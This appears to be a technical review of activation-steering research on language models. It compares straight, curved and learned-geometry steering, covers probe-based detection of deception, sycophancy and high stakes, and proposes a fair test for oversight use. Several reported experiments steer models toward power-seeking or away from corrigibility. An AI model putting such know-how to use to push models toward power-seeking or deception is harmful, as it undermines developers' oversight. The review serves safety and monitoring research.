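Two findings about the probes were less robust. In the reproduction, interpolated probes matched directly trained ones much less closely than Sarfati and colleagues had reported, even with the original code. Sarfati and colleagues also found that the family of probes spanned fewer dimensions in the last layer than in the layers before it. This drop disappeared when the same probes were trained with a different optimizer, so it came at least partly from the training method. A curve through average activations is therefore safer for steering than one through probe weights.

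### Curved steering with fewer labels

Manifold steering needs a label for every example and the correct order of the values. Most oversight datasets have only two labels, such as "power-seeking" and "not power-seeking". *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs only those two labels.

The method uses kernel principal component analysis. It maps each activation a to new coordinates φ(a), which can include squares and products of the original entries, as in a quadratic probe. It then moves in a straight line between the class averages in the new coordinates, which corresponds to a curved path through the original space. If ẑ is the direction between those averages, the steered activation is

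a′ = φ⁻¹(φ(a) + α·ẑ) + r

The inverse φ⁻¹ is approximate, so r restores the part of the activation that the new coordinates don't capture. Because the mapping is curved, the same α can move two activations by different distances and in different directions.

Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 example conversations per concept and tested two small models. For each of four behaviours, they measured how much steering raised the probability of the multiple-choice answer that matched the behaviour. "Corrigible" here means willing to accept correction.

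| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16% | 47% | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 15% | 28% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Self-awareness | 14% | 24% | 0.6% | 25.4% |
| Corrigible | 21% | 17% | 2.1% | 93.4% |

The curved method beat straight steering in seven of the eight comparisons, including power-seeking in both models. This is the best evidence so far that curved steering can work better on something close to an oversight concept. The curved method did less well when the models wrote their own text, winning three comparisons, tying one and losing four across humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness. In Llama, straight steering raised the rudeness score by 85.7 points out of 100, compared with 26.1 for curved steering.

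The multiple-choice results also have weaknesses. The table gives each method's largest effect, even if one method disturbed the model's other behaviour more than the other did. A step of α also differs in size between the new coordinates and the original ones, so straight steering may have had little effect on Phi partly because its steps were too small.

The study also doesn't establish that these concepts are curved. Raval and colleagues trained neural networks to compress the activations, then compared the length of the shortest path between two points with the straight-line distance in the compressed space. But the units of a compressed space are arbitrary, so the ratio of these two lengths can differ from 1 even when the activations are flat. The method's flexibility might explain its gains even if there is no curvature.

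Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, replace the labels with the model's own outputs. The developer supplies a list of possible answers, such as the seven days, but doesn't have to label the prompts or put the answers in order. A neural network φ learns to place two activations far apart if they lead to different answer probabilities and close together if they lead to similar ones. The method then finds the path between two activations that is shortest by this measure. If J is the matrix of φ's slopes at a point on the path, a small step Δ has length

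√(‖JΔ‖² + ε‖Δ‖²)

A step that changes the answers a lot therefore counts as long. The second term gives all other steps a small length, so that the path doesn't wander.

The table shows how far each method's outputs were from normal ones on the same four tasks. Lower is better, and the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task (number of answers) | Straight | Curve through labelled averages | Learned geometry |
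|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays (7) | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months (12) | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters (22) | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages (about 91) | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned geometry gave more natural paths when there were few possible answers and less natural ones when there were many, but it moved the model more strongly in every task. At the end of the weekday paths, the model's top answer was the intended day in 76% of cases, compared with 29% for the other two methods.

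This comparison was uneven because the learned method replaced all 4,096 entries of the activation, while the other two changed only a 64-dimensional part of it. When Oozeer and colleagues confined the learned method to those 64 dimensions, no version of it steered the model better than a straight line. They leave the fairest control, a straight path through all 4,096 entries, for future work. Until someone runs it, we can't say how much of the gain came from the curve and how much from changing more of the activation.

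The second and third columns also conflict with the manifold-steering results, where a curve through labelled averages was clearly better than a straight path. One possible reason is that neither method moved the model much in this test, so there was little difference to measure. Oozeer and colleagues also used the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. The benefit of a fitted curve may therefore depend on the set-up, even for weekdays.

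### Why some steering vectors are unreliable

Straight steering works well for some behaviours and badly for others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for ways to predict how well it would work for a given behaviour, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun took 250 questions, subtracted the activation for the answer that lacks the behaviour from the activation for the answer that shows it, and averaged the differences to get a steering vector.

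Two measurements of the training data predicted how well the vector would work on new questions:

- **Agreement.** This is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. When it was higher, steering had a larger effect and pushed fewer answers the wrong way.
- **Separation.** This is the distance between the two classes along the steering vector, in standard deviations. Behaviours with better-separated classes were easier to steer.

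Calculating both before any steering takes little compute. In the least steerable datasets, many of the individual differences were close to perpendicular to the steering vector.

Braun suggests that steering fails when a straight direction poorly approximates a non-linear representation. But low agreement between the differences and the steering vector is weak evidence of a curve. If the differences turn evenly through 60 degrees along an arc, their average cosine with the steering vector is still 0.95, and if they turn through a half circle, it is 0.64. Noise can lower it much further. If each difference is the sum of a shared direction and random noise three times as long, the average cosine is only about 0.32, even though the concept's representation is straight. Several distinct concepts under one label would also lower it.

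The earlier comparison of directions across levels and topics can distinguish these explanations. A curved path may help if the directions turn steadily with the level, while separate steering vectors are a better choice if the directions differ by topic. If the directions agree once the noise is averaged out, the signal may be too weak to steer with.

The exact direction of a steering vector may matter less than one would expect. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, such as with or without instructions and worked examples. For a given behaviour, the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

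### Directions for detection and directions for steering

The best probe can be a poor steering vector even if the concept is perfectly straight. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* explains why with a family of directions:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ describes how activations vary within each class. When λ is very large, w_λ points along the difference of means. As λ gets smaller, w_λ avoids or cancels more of the noise. Logistic regression does the same in the two-entry example at the start, and w_λ has the same drawback for steering.

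The study compared these directions in three models, for truthfulness and for positive sentiment. It adjusted the strength of each push so that all changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. Detection was best at a fairly small λ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with directions much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference of means when both had the same side effect.

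The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for steering matched the ones used for the probe. The study supports the difference of means as a good default, but not always the best choice.

Bajwa and Poesio compared detection and steering on concepts closer to oversight, and measured the effect of steering in two ways. In the first, the model read a transcript without the behaviour and answered whether the behaviour was present. If D is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is

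(D_steered − D_without) / (D_with − D_without)

The score is 0 if steering did nothing and 1 if it made the model judge the transcript as it would a real example of the behaviour. In the second test, the model wrote its own response under steering, and another model rated it from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence.

On real conversations unlike the training data, logistic regression was the best detector of high stakes, with an AUROC of 0.774 compared with 0.737 for the difference of means. But the difference of means was better at steering the model's judgement, with an effect of 1.34 at twice the normal dose compared with 0.32 for logistic regression. Deception followed the same pattern, although no direction had much effect on one of its two test sets.

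For sycophancy, the best detector on new data was a difference of means taken from the last token, with an AUROC of 0.879. The best steering vector came from a logistic regression that learned which tokens to weight. But Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with the last-token direction. For steering, they averaged the difference of means over the whole reply, which diluted the few words that distinguish a sycophantic answer from a candid one. The choice of tokens may therefore explain why the best method for detection was not the best for steering.

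On new data, steering changed the model's writing much less than its judgement. For high stakes, steering raised the rating from 1.67 to at most 2.38. In deception tests built around role-play, the rating moved by at most 1.3 points, while coherence fell to 4.12 or below at the largest doses. For sycophancy, steering with the difference of means at the normal dose raised the rating of the written replies from about 1 to 9.4, but made the model less likely to judge a transcript as sycophantic. Coherence also fell to 4.2, so the high rating may partly reflect damaged text.

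None of these experiments tested whether steering can stop a behaviour that the model is already showing, which is what a developer would usually want to do. Bajwa and Poesio started only from examples without the behaviour, and pushing those examples further away from it had no consistent effect.

### A fair test for curved steering

Curved steering has beaten straight steering on multiple-choice tests of power-seeking in two small models, and on corrigibility in one of them. We can't tell from these results whether it has fewer side effects when steering those concepts. None of the four curved-steering studies tested deception, refusal, reward hacking or evaluation awareness. The clearest reductions in side effects are for weekdays, months and lists of numbers, where the researchers knew the correct order and could recognise a normal output.

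A developer who wants to try curved steering on a concept such as stakes should first improve the straight baseline. Adding a fixed amount overshoots when an activation already shows the concept. Instead, the developer can move each activation to a chosen position c along the steering direction v, scaled to length 1:

x′ = x + (c − v·x)·v

An activation already at c doesn't change. This method doesn't follow a curve, but it prevents the largest departures from normal activity and needs no extra labels.

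The curved method and this baseline should change the same layer and the same number of dimensions. The developer can run both on unrelated text and adjust their strengths until they change the model's next-word predictions by the same amount. The better method is then the one that changes the model's written behaviour more on topics left out of the fitting data. The test should include intermediate strengths, where a curve has an advantage, and examples that already show the unwanted behaviour.

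Some answers change under almost any push, so a random direction with the same side effect is a useful control. In the study of detection and steering directions, a push towards "I don't know" raised three models' abstention rates by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions they had been getting wrong with low confidence. A random push raised the rates on those questions by only 1 to 9 points. The directed push also raised abstention by up to 7 points on questions the models had been answering correctly.

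Steering only when a probe raises an alarm can reduce the extra abstentions on correctly answered questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut them from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the benefit. In Gemma-3-12B, where they were already below 1 point, it barely reduced them. A developer can then use logistic regression to decide when to steer, and the difference of means, or a curve if it passes the test, to decide how.
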